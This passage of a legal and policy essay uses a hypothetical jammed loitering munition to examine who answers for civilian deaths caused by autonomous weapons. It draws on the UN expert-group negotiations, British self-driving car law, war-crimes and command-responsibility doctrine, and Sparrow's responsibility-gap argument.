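States made it harder to use the text against the engineer when they removed the references to design and development. The December version required them to take every prohibition and measure into account at those stages. The adopted report still covers some of the engineer's work, because it contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, including legal reviews. But the reviews assess whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still have a badly chosen threshold. The chair also removed a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He thought some delegations would never accept binding treaty language there, and that softer language would weaken existing obligations. That paragraph would have applied to the state that built the munition, even if another state had fired it.

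The loss of the reference to ethics probably matters less to an investigator, who can reconstruct events without it. The reference would have supported asking separately whether the commander should have allowed autonomous pursuit near civilians, even if the law permitted it.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the report narrows the applicable law from international law in general to IHL. The chair used the broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". When the United States proposed similar words on 1 September, Norway understood them to include human rights law wherever it applies in war, according to the United Nations transcript. The difference could affect an inquiry into the deaths, because human rights law imposes its own duties to investigate killings.

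States also argued over who would investigate incidents. The draft required effective internal mechanisms for doing so, and Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, calling it interference in domestic affairs. Pakistan answered that the paragraph prescribed no forum, institution or procedure. On 3 September the chair shortened it to what he called the essence. Even the longer December version left the investigation to the state that had used the weapon and contained no duty to preserve data about a change of mode.

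### Before activation, or until impact?

The other main dispute was over when people must exercise control. In May 2025 the chair asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a system selects and engages a target. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records their answers. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said it does not. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the system selects a target. France also gave most emphasis to programming and mission limits, but wanted the operator to be able to monitor the system's reliability in use and, in some situations, deactivate it where feasible.

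Russia accepted that limits on targets, time and area, along with timely intervention and deactivation, can serve as human control, but insisted that each state choose its own methods. The United States objected to the concept of context-appropriate human judgement and control. It argued that no treaty or customary rule requires it, that states understand it differently, and that control is only one of several means of complying with international humanitarian law. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules and specific measures for applying them.

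Austria held that people need control during both development and the engagement. Varella also reports Human Rights Watch's argument that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. Someone has to apply the proportionality rule, for instance, in surroundings that may change quickly, and an off switch helps only if the operator has time to use it.

The ICRC took a position between these. In its view, IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC argues for restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a target's status can change between the human decision and the strike. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target when a commander authorises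 the attack but not when the weapon arrives, while a tank's status is much less likely to change. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

South Africa associated *control* with operating and engaging with the weapon, and *judgement* with deciding when, how and under what conditions to use it. It wanted the text to set out both responsibilities explicitly. This distinction would help after an incident. In the munition case, the commander exercised judgement by permitting autonomous pursuit, while the operator had control until the jamming started. The December text did not separate the two in this way, and its paragraphs on accountability did not assign either to a particular role.

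By September 2026 the dispute had narrowed to a few words. The chair proposed that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that this determination could become a substitute for control, because a commander who made it in good faith would meet the requirement whether or not he could constrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

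Ireland proposed a different sentence that would require people to remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel had similar concerns. It also opposed the chair's version, because that might require a human determination for each use, and wanted the text to recognise measures taken before use.

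Norway supported Ireland but added that people need this capacity "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Its delegate relied on the duty of constant care in the First Additional Protocol and denied that the wording meant constant direct control. If the law requires someone to make a judgement at a certain point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

Norway's explanation resolves much of Singapore's objection. A crew under missile attack may have no new legal question to consider in the few seconds available, so its earlier judgement can suffice. In practice, though, an enemy can remove the capacity Norway's proposal requires by jamming the link to the weapon. Armed forces would therefore have to make their weapons break off when the link fails, or use them only where they expect no relevant change.

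States disagreed even about the order of the words. Israel welcomed the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" because it thought people would tend to read the older phrase as meaning ongoing human control over the system. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. The adopted report uses the newer order, and the chair said the report also specifies how people exercise this control and judgement.

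Before the report's adoption, Türkiye put its own interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it understood that the references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use and create no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It also read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Türkiye's position on constant control hardly differs from Norway's. The two states may differ over a weapon that nobody can reach when circumstances change, a case Türkiye's statement does not address.

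### Two more years

States agreed on the report but not on what should follow it. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye had also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

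The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November and ended early on the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the proposal failed and that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia led to a weaker agreement. States gave a group of governmental experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

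Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Even that majority cannot force a decision in a forum that works by consensus. The new mandate lets supporters of a treaty reopen the September wording on timing and traceability, but it also lets opponents of a treaty reopen what they conceded.

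### The munition under the September text

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the text covers. On 4 September the chair recorded the understanding that coverage depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The loitering munition would therefore be covered if it can identify, select and engage a vehicle without an operator, even if its makers meant it only to pursue marked targets. The Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on what a weapon is intended to do.

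The paragraph also appears to exclude systems when the people conducting the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. The operator did this at 4:00, but the munition struck something else. A state could argue that the munition failed to follow a human choice, as a homing missile sometimes does, and so lies outside the text. Critics could reply that it demonstrated the relevant capability at 4:40. During the negotiations, one delegation objected to a proposal to apply the exclusion only if people also determined the moment of engagement, because it thought the choice of target was what mattered. The proposed wording would cover the munition more clearly, since after the jamming its software also determined when it dived.

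If the text does apply, Türkiye's interpretation supports the commander's decision to authorise the 4:25 switch in advance. The new target at 4:40 is harder to assess because the December text did not define "mission parameter", and the definition could decide whether the munition complied. If the marked truck was a mission parameter, the software changed it without human intervention. If the parameters were only a type of vehicle and an area, the software may have stayed within them.

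The provision on deactivation has a similar weakness. Under the December wording, a weapon would comply if people could deactivate it in time or if it could destroy or deactivate itself. The wording does not specify whether a radio-operated switch is enough when the enemy can jam the radio. The munition does not meet Norway's standard of control at 4:40, because circumstances had changed and nobody could act on a new judgement. Under the narrower reading that Pakistan feared, the commander's assessment before launch could be enough.

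Responsibility for the deaths remains unclear for a related reason. The December text makes states and individuals responsible for their *decisions* about autonomous weapons, and nothing suggests that the final session changed this. The engineer chose the threshold, the commander chose autonomous pursuit and the operator chose the truck, but no person decided to attack the second vehicle. Pakistan argued that responsibility should also extend to the consequences of such decisions. That would make the deaths part of all three people's responsibility, but investigators would still need a rule for how far each person's responsibility extends once the software has chosen a different target.

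## How road-traffic law assigns responsibility when a vehicle hands over control

Road-traffic law has settled some questions that the military rules and the Geneva drafts leave open, because a court has to know whom, if anyone, to convict when a car driving itself runs a red light. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* specifies who is responsible for the driving before, during and after a change of control. Much of the Act follows a January 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms.

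### Authorising a car to drive itself

The transport secretary must authorise a car before it may legally drive itself. The authorisation covers a particular feature, such as motorway driving, which must let the car travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that needs its driver to watch the road therefore doesn't qualify. By the same test, a weapon with a human on the loop would not be autonomous, and its supervisor would be in the position of a driver.

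Each authorisation specifies how to switch the feature on and off, where and in what circumstances it meets the test, and whether someone must be ready to drive. It also requires an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test, and must have the money and competence to do so. A public register lists its name. If the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the transport secretary can penalise the company or suspend the authorisation.

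### What happens at the handover

A driver who switches on a feature that requires someone ready to drive becomes the *user-in-charge*, a person who is in the car and in a position to control it but isn't doing so. Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives this person immunity from offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding. The immunity doesn't cover users who tamper with the equipment to run the feature outside its authorised places and circumstances. Users also commit an offence if, when the feature came on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the car was in too dangerous a state for such use. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

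When the car meets conditions it can't handle, it may issue a *transition demand*, which tells the user to take control by the end of a *transition period*. The transport secretary must set requirements designed to ensure that users can perceive the demand, have long enough to take over and receive another alert when the period ends. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The Act doesn't specify the length of the period in seconds. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds, but the Law Commissions found no accepted figure for how long people need to take over.

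Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway when it starts to snow. Its self-driving feature is not authorised for snow, and its transition period is ten seconds.

| Seconds after the demand | Event | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The car drives itself | The company, to the regulator |
| 0 | The car issues a transition demand | Still the company |
| 6, if the user responds | The user takes control | The user, except for results of the car's earlier driving that a careful driver could not have prevented |
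| 10, if the user does not respond | The transition period ends | The user, although the car is still controlling itself |
| 15 | The car stops in its lane, as its authorisation allows | The user |
| 15, if the software fails | The car swerves into a lorry instead of stopping | The company, because the car did not deal safely with an unresponsive user |

The exception at six seconds covers problems that already exist when the user takes over. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of their report, gives the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before the handover. For a moment the user is driving illegally and may be unable to avoid a collision. The Act protects them unless their driving after the handover falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence.

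Ten seconds after the demand to take over, the user becomes legally responsible for the driving, even if the software is still doing it. The Law Commissions wanted this rule because safety depends on users responding. Ignoring the demand is not itself an offence, so a user whose car parks safely and legally has committed none. But if the car stops in a live motorway lane, the user may be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, or even of dangerous driving. The Act deliberately separates responsibility from control, but only after the user has had a warning and time to act.

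Users who claim immunity must prove that they were in charge, rather than driving, and that no transition period had expired. If they claim instead that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, the outcome may depend on the car's records. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended that cars record where the system switched on and off and where any detected collision happened. The Act allows the transport secretary to require companies to collect and share information but leaves the details to regulations.

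An Act of 2018 covers compensation separately. The insurer pays people injured by a car that is driving itself, and they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

Most of this scheme was not yet operating in 2026. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to 12 June 2026, still marked the part on authorisation as prospective. Until it is in force, nobody can authorise a car, so nobody can become a user-in-charge and no court has tested the handover rule. Amended offences on tampering and unsuitable parts took effect on 1 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Digital Policy Alert also reports that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May. Restrictions on marketing cars as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates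 to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*.

### Why the Act does not use levels

The car industry has its own scale of autonomy, six levels published by the engineering body SAE International. The Law Commissions declined to base liability on it. A level describes what the designers intend, and SAE acknowledges that no complete set of tests can verify it. People working in the field disagreed about what each level covered, and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 was especially unclear. At level 3 a person must take over if the system can't continue, while at level 4 the car can reach a stable stop by itself. But a stable stop can mean halting in the lane, which some level 3 cars can also do.

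Their main argument was that technology improves by degrees, but "humans either pay attention or they do not". Research had shown that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it. Someone who has been told they may look away can't fairly be held responsible for failing to notice a hazard. For liability, then, a car is either driving itself or not. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), an engineering paper from University College London, describes them as finding the levels of automation legally meaningless. That is stronger than their own wording, since they still thought people needed the levels for policy debates and for comparing countries.

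German law is less clear about when the driver must take over. According to the Law Commissions, a 2017 amendment to the road traffic act lets drivers turn their attention away while the system drives, but they must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over when the car prompts them, and also when they realise from "obvious circumstances" that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Examples raised in the upper house of parliament included important road signs and bad weather. If the snow in the example begins and the car issues no demand, a British user would keep the immunity, but a German driver might have a duty to act, depending on how obvious the snow was.

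The German rule gives a person who notices the snow a legal reason to intervene. The Law Commissions thought the rule asked too much of someone who is reading or watching a film. They also feared that lawmakers would fill such lists with whatever the software could not handle, and that companies could then blame users for the software's failures.

Military operators are closer to the German driver, because their duty under the law of war to call off a mistaken attack applies whether or not the software has alerted them. If the munition's radio link had still been working at 4:40 and the operator had seen the wrong vehicle on the screen, the lack of an alert would have been no defence. Armed forces could copy the British timetable for a handover, but they could not give the operator the immunity that British law provides.

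The choice between driving and self-driving also depends on treating driving as one task, with steering, braking and watching the road all passing to the car together. A weapon's functions can pass to software at different times, as when the munition's software took over steering at 4:25 and chose a new target at 4:40. A military rule could still avoid levels of autonomy, but it would have to be applied to each function separately, according to whether a person or the software was performing it.

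### Would the road rules work for armed forces?

British road-traffic rules already cover military systems to a small extent. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies its provisions on users-in-charge to vehicles and people in the public service of the Crown, which presumably includes a soldier in an army lorry on a public road. The rules would not cover the same lorry in a closed depot, because the scheme is limited to roads and other public places. The operator of a munition could not be a user-in-charge anywhere, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle.

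*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* treats the principles for lethal autonomous weapons as analogous to those for cars. It concludes that, for all such systems, an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. That aim is reasonable, but the road scheme achieves it partly because of conditions that armed forces often lack.

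| What the road rules depend on | Weapon | Unarmed military vehicle | Drone under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved places and circumstances | Partly: officials can approve missions and environments, but the enemy can change them | Yes on public roads, doubtful near fighting | Doubtful: it may be unable to tell whether it is still within them |
| A company that answers for the software | Usually only as far as its contract provides | Possibly, if the army buys an authorised model and does not modify it | As for other drones, but the company can blame the jamming |
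| A safe stop | Depends on the task | Usually in peacetime, not in an ambush | Sometimes, if it can still navigate home or land |
| Recorded data | The strike may destroy it | Yes, if the vehicle survives | Transmission stops, so investigators may need to recover the drone |
| Civilian courts and regulators | Seldom: armed forces mostly investigate themselves | Yes on public roads at home | Seldom in combat |

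An unarmed lorry on a public road at home has nearly everything the scheme needs. The cases in the other two columns have much less of it, and a single incident can combine the weaknesses of both. In the munition case, jamming cut the link at 4:20, so the operator's station would have received no data about the switch at 4:25 or the new target at 4:40. Any record on board was probably destroyed at 4:50.

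Even so, armed forces could copy several of the rules without any new technology. An order could specify who answers for each function before and after a switch, and what event transfers responsibility. Under the Act, a user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat keeps a driver's duties until someone else takes charge or the feature turns off. A similar rule would keep an outgoing commander answerable at a change of shift until a named successor took over.

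The offence of using a car in an obviously dangerous state would suit advance authorisation. The commander who permitted autonomous pursuit would answer for dangers that were obvious at the time, such as heavy civilian traffic near the target. Under the Act, a transition period begins only when the car communicates its demand. A jammed munition cannot communicate a demand, so by the same logic its operator would never become responsible for what the software did next. The armed force has no equivalent of the authorised company, so it would have to name someone else. It could create an equivalent in its own regulations, at least for responsibility within the organisation.

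The analogy fails when an enemy causes the transition. Road law treats deliberate interference as a crime. The Act extends the offence of tampering to a car's software, and in England and Wales someone who unlawfully endangers road users, and so causes an automated vehicle to kill, faces up to 14 years in prison. In war, jamming is an ordinary tactic, so an armed force can't expect a court to shift the blame to the enemy's jamming crew. A car company can collect data on how often it snows and how often users fail to take over, but an enemy who learns what a munition does without its link can jam it when and where that behaviour causes the most trouble.

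The lack of a safe default is an even greater obstacle. The Law Commissions accepted stopping in lane with hazard lights flashing as the minimum for a car whose user does not respond, although they knew it could be dangerous. For a munition sent to destroy one truck, breaking off and crashing on empty ground may be a reasonable equivalent. The attacker would lose the munition and perhaps the target, but the civilians at 4:50 would have been spared. An air-defence battery that stops firing during a missile attack may leave the people it protects to be killed, and a supply lorry that halts in an ambush may trap the vehicles behind it. A regulator can decide once what a whole type of car should do when nobody responds, but a commander may have to decide for each mission.

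## Why the law of war and criminal law do not settle who answers

Unless an armed force's orders include something like the British handover timetable, a prosecutor or a victim's family has to establish who answers for the deaths at 4:50 under rules that states and courts developed for human attackers. They have six main legal routes.

| Route | Who answers | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
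| State responsibility | The state whose forces launched the munition | Conduct of the state that breached one of its international obligations |
| War crimes prosecution | An individual | A prohibited act, with intent and knowledge unless the offence carries another standard |
| Command responsibility | A commander | A crime by forces under the commander's effective control, which the commander knew or should have known about and, through poor control, failed to prevent or punish |
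| Weapons review | The state | A new weapon or method of warfare whose legality the state failed to assess |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A duty, and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it |
| Civil claim | The manufacturer | A defect or a lack of reasonable care that caused the harm |

Suppose that the marked truck carried ammunition, which made it a lawful target, and that nobody on the launching side wanted to hit civilians.

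### The state that launched the munition

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers disobey orders. Soldiers launched the munition and a commander authorised autonomous pursuit, so the strike is the state's conduct whether a person or the software was steering.

The transition makes a breach harder to prove. The deaths alone don't establish one, and a lawyer for the families would have to decide whether to treat the flight as one attack or two. If the whole flight was one attack, the commander assessed it before launch, and the state can argue that it took all feasible precautions against a lost link. If the lock-on at 4:40 began a second attack, nobody verified its target or weighed its likely harm, which looks like a plain breach. The First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle whether there were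 one or two.

Even a good claim may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held, in a case between Germany and Italy, that states are immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces do during an armed conflict. Families therefore depend mostly on their own government to take up the claim, or on voluntary payments.

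A successful claim would still not identify the person at fault. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), keeps individual and state responsibility separate. Under its *Individual criminal responsibility* article, the rules on individuals do not affect the responsibility of states.

### Intent, recklessness and near-certainty

The ICC can try individuals for war crimes such as intentionally directing an attack against civilians. By default, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires that the accused meant to engage in the conduct and either meant to cause the consequence or was aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

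None of the three people in the munition case meets that standard on the facts so far. The operator meant to destroy the truck and knew nothing of the second vehicle. The commander meant the munition to keep chasing the truck. The engineer knew that any threshold lets through some false matches, but had no particular attack in mind. Since no one chose the second vehicle at 4:40, a prosecutor has to look for a guilty state of mind at an earlier moment.

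At those earlier moments the commander and the engineer were at most aware of a risk, and lawyers dispute whether that is enough. In the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, an ICC pre-trial chamber accepted in 2007 that knowingly taking a risk could satisfy Article 30. Another chamber rejected this in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case described the standard as virtual certainty. In the Galić case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. Article 30 also begins with the words "unless otherwise provided", so lawyers can argue that a particular war crime carries a lower standard. The United States and Russia have not joined the ICC. National courts apply their own standards, and recklessness or gross negligence is often enough for manslaughter.

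To see how much depends on this dispute, suppose tests put the chance that any one launch ends as this one did, with a lost link, a lost target and a strike on a civilian vehicle, at 2 per cent. A commander who knows the figure and launches anyway might be reckless if the target was trivial, but is nowhere near certain of killing civilians. Now suppose the same commander launches 200 munitions over a campaign. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Article 30 does not specify whether to consider the single launch or the whole campaign, though a court that must convict for a particular attack would probably look at the single launch.

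The 2 per cent also combines the chances of several events. Once the link and the target are both lost, the chance of a wrong strike may be one in three. A commander who has read that morning's reports of jamming therefore knows of a much greater danger than one who has read only the test results, so a prosecutor should look for those reports first.

### Command responsibility without a guilty subordinate

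Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not commit themselves. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes because the commander failed to control them properly. It requires that the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against them.

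This route fails in the munition case because no subordinate committed a crime. The operator marked a lawful target. The software is not a member of the forces in any ordinary sense, and a court that treated it as one would still have to find that it had the intent a war crime requires. If the operator had watched the truck drive into a crowded market at 4:15 and deliberately let the attack continue despite having time to abort it, the operator might have committed a crime for which the commander could also answer.

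A change of shift also makes effective control hard to establish. If the commander who authorised autonomous pursuit goes off duty at 4:10, that officer no longer controls the unit when the munition switches mode. The officer who takes over controls the unit but never authorised the switch and may not have heard of it.

The fault standard also differs between courts. The Yugoslav tribunal asked whether a commander "had reason to know", which its judges took to mean that the commander had information indicating a risk of crimes. The ICC's "should have known" standard also covers a commander who never sought that information. Losing data after jamming would help a commander under the tribunal's test, but the ICC could still ask why the commander had not read the test reports before launch.

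In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, goes beyond prosecution and uses this doctrine to define how much control a commander needs over an autonomous weapon. His account fits the munition closely. The commander may instruct the weapon to continue if the link fails, provided the law permits the mission without human supervision. Otherwise, the commander must instruct it to stop attacking when the link fails. If the weapon cannot take such instructions, commanders should plan for areas with jamming as though it had no supervisor.

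Miller argues that commanders must also know how often the weapon mistakes civilian objects for targets. A commander whose anti-tank weapon has a high error rate might confine it to a stretch of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks. An investigator following Miller would ask what the munition's commander knew about traffic near the truck, and whether an order to break off at 4:25 was possible.

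This is persuasive as a standard of care. But Matthew Miller also holds that commanders who fail to take the necessary measures may be criminally liable for the weapon's inappropriate use of force. This overlooks the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. Unless a legislature makes it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon carelessly, a prosecutor would have to charge the commander with a crime he or she personally committed, which raises the dispute about recklessness again.

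### Weapons reviews and military discipline

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers need tests of accuracy, reliability and foreseeable effects, and they may restrict a weapon's use.

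If the reviewers tested the munition only under an operator's control, and not after its link fails, the state has arguably never reviewed the weapon that struck at 4:50. A software update can cause the same problem years later. A 2026 opinion article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, reports that scholars are still debating whether a state must repeat the review when the model inside an AI targeting aid changes. It urges Australia to publish a trigger for such reviews. The duty to review falls on the state, and the protocol sets no penalty for a poor review. After an incident, the review is useful mainly as evidence, because its file may show what the armed force knew about the munition and whom it told.

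Disciplinary proceedings can hold an individual responsible with less proof. US military law, for example, punishes service members for dereliction of duty if they neglected a duty they knew or should have known about. Identifying that duty is the hard part. If no order covered the switch at 4:25, the operator and the commander can both say they broke no order. The article on The Cove describes the same difficulty for a commander who has ninety seconds to act on an AI system's recommendation, because published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard that commander must meet.

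An armed force can also remove a commander without proving that the commander broke any specific order, as a navy may do with a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) explains such removals as a penalty for failing to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision. The munition's commander might lose the post on similar grounds for sending out a weapon the unit did not understand. But the company's engineer is outside military discipline, and the end of the commander's career may mean little to the families.

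### Suing the manufacturer

The families might sue the engineer's employer, since it has more money than the engineer. They would have to prove that the munition was defective or the company was careless, and that this caused the deaths. The transition makes causation harder to prove, because the threshold did no harm until jamming cut the link and the commander's authorisation took effect. The company can also argue that the army wanted a low threshold.

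In the United States the company has two further defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The munition's maker would have a strong defence under this test if the army had approved the threshold itself. Its defence would be weaker if the army had specified only a hit rate, or if the company's engineers had seen the software switch to the wrong vehicles after losing a target and had not told the army.

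The second defence can end a case before anyone examines the design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of people killed when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner. Some of the claims were against companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. The court held that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the armed forces fire at, even by mistake.

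Elsewhere a company may rely on the "state of the art" defence, which excuses defects that no reasonably practicable test could have revealed when it made the product. This defence suits changes of mode well, because testers can check separately how the munition behaves when it loses its link and how it recognises trucks, but they can't try every combination of jamming, dust and passing traffic.

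### Liability as a matter of detail

Small changes to the facts have altered the result on almost every route. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) build a theory on this observation in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*. They argue that liability in human-machine teams, where information and commands pass in both directions, depends on the specifics of the interaction. In one of their scenarios, a pilot attacks a convoy that sensor drones have wrongly classed as military. In another, a ship's captain rejects the machine's correct assessment that an allied aircraft is harmless and fires on it. Both cases have a human in the loop, but the machine makes the mistake in the first and the human makes it in the second.

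Earlier writers set three conditions for blaming someone. The person must know the relevant facts, have suitable alternatives and be free to choose between them. In the munition case, whether someone meets these conditions varies from person to person and from minute to minute.

| Person and moment | Knowledge | Alternatives | Freedom to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, during development | Knew that a low threshold accepts more false targets, but not where anyone would use it | A higher threshold, or software that breaks off when it loses its target | Within the army's specification |
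| Commander, before launch | Knew the plan and perhaps the error rate | An order to break off if the link failed | Yes, unless the situation was desperate |
| Operator, 4:00 | Saw the truck | Waiting, or not marking it | Yes |
| Operator, 4:40 | Saw nothing | None | None |

If the link had lasted until 4:45, the last row would be different even though the mode and the rules were the same. The operator would have had the wrong vehicle on the screen for five seconds, and a court would have to decide whether that was long enough to notice, understand and abort.

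Walker-Munro and Assaad propose handling such cases with the *chain of responsibility*, a model from Australian road-freight law. Everyone who influences a shipment has a duty to keep it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and after an accident investigators check every link. For a military system, the chain would run from design through manufacture, testing and contract negotiation to use abroad. An inquiry could blame inadequate testing or a repairer's faulty part without having to establish whether the human or the machine "made" the final decision.

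This seems to undercut their own starting point. If nobody needs to know who made the decision, it is unclear why the details of the interaction should determine liability. The two claims are consistent only if the details matter as evidence of what each person could practicably have done. On that reading, the proposal helps with the munition. It also requires that a human decision-maker be able to intervene at any time during a deployment, which was not possible with the munition from 4:20 onwards. The fault would then lie with whoever fielded or launched it in that condition. But the scheme would need new legislation to protect foreign civilians in combat. Walker-Munro and Assaad also concede that it does little about military secrecy or software whose reasoning nobody can follow, and that it may make the state-of-the-art defence available.

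### No fault, no proof, or too many faults

Three different problems can leave the families without an answer, though people often call them all a responsibility gap. The munition case can illustrate each one with a few added facts.

Sometimes nobody is at fault. Suppose the engineer chose the threshold that the best available tests supported, the commander had current surveillance of an empty road, and a civilian vehicle of the same model as the truck pulled out of a barn at 4:35. Civilians died even though everyone acted reasonably. The state could pay compensation, but an inquiry that had to name a culprit would end up blaming someone who was not at fault.

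In other cases someone is at fault but nobody can prove it. Suppose the unit held munitions with two versions of the software, one known to be unreliable, and kept no list of which was which. The strike destroyed the only evidence. Better records would show who was at fault. Filler argues that AI systems can keep such records in more detail than human memory can, though he warns that traceability alone does not hold anyone to account.

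Several people may also share the fault. Suppose tests supported a threshold of 0.80 and the engineer set it at 0.70, while the commander relied on a traffic report that was twelve hours old. The second vehicle scored 0.74. A threshold of 0.80 would have prevented the strike, and so would a current report, because the commander would then have refused autonomous pursuit. Both people are blameworthy to some degree, but perhaps neither mistake is serious enough for a criminal conviction, and the law of war has no rule for adding the two together.

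### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap concerns the case in which nobody is at fault. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It makes no targeting error and has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. He asks whom a court should try, and argues as follows:

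1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The candidates are the people who designed the weapon, the commander who ordered its use and the machine.
3. The designers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous system would choose, and may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong target.
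4. The commander is not responsible either once the machine really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence its actions without determining them.
5. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot undergo punishment.
6. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

The first premise rests on respect for the people who die. Sparrow holds that killing enemies when no one answers for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do.

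Sparrow's argument, by his own account, doesn't yet apply to something like the munition. He thought weapons that merely pursue a target out of human reach raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The software at 4:40 made a recognition error rather than a decision based on reasons. But Sparrow expected enemies to attack the communication links that allow human oversight, which would give armed forces a motive to let weapons act alone. He also thought a version of the problem arises when a pilot decides to fire but relies on an AI system's identification of the target.

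### What the replies leave unsolved

Most critics attack the fourth premise. One reply is that commanders answer for using an autonomous weapon just as they answer for ordering artillery fire, knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow reports that armed forces favour this reply, but argues that it becomes unfair as weapons grow more autonomous, because it punishes officers for choices they did not control. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) disagrees. He argues that politicians and commanders who use a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same knowledge share that responsibility.

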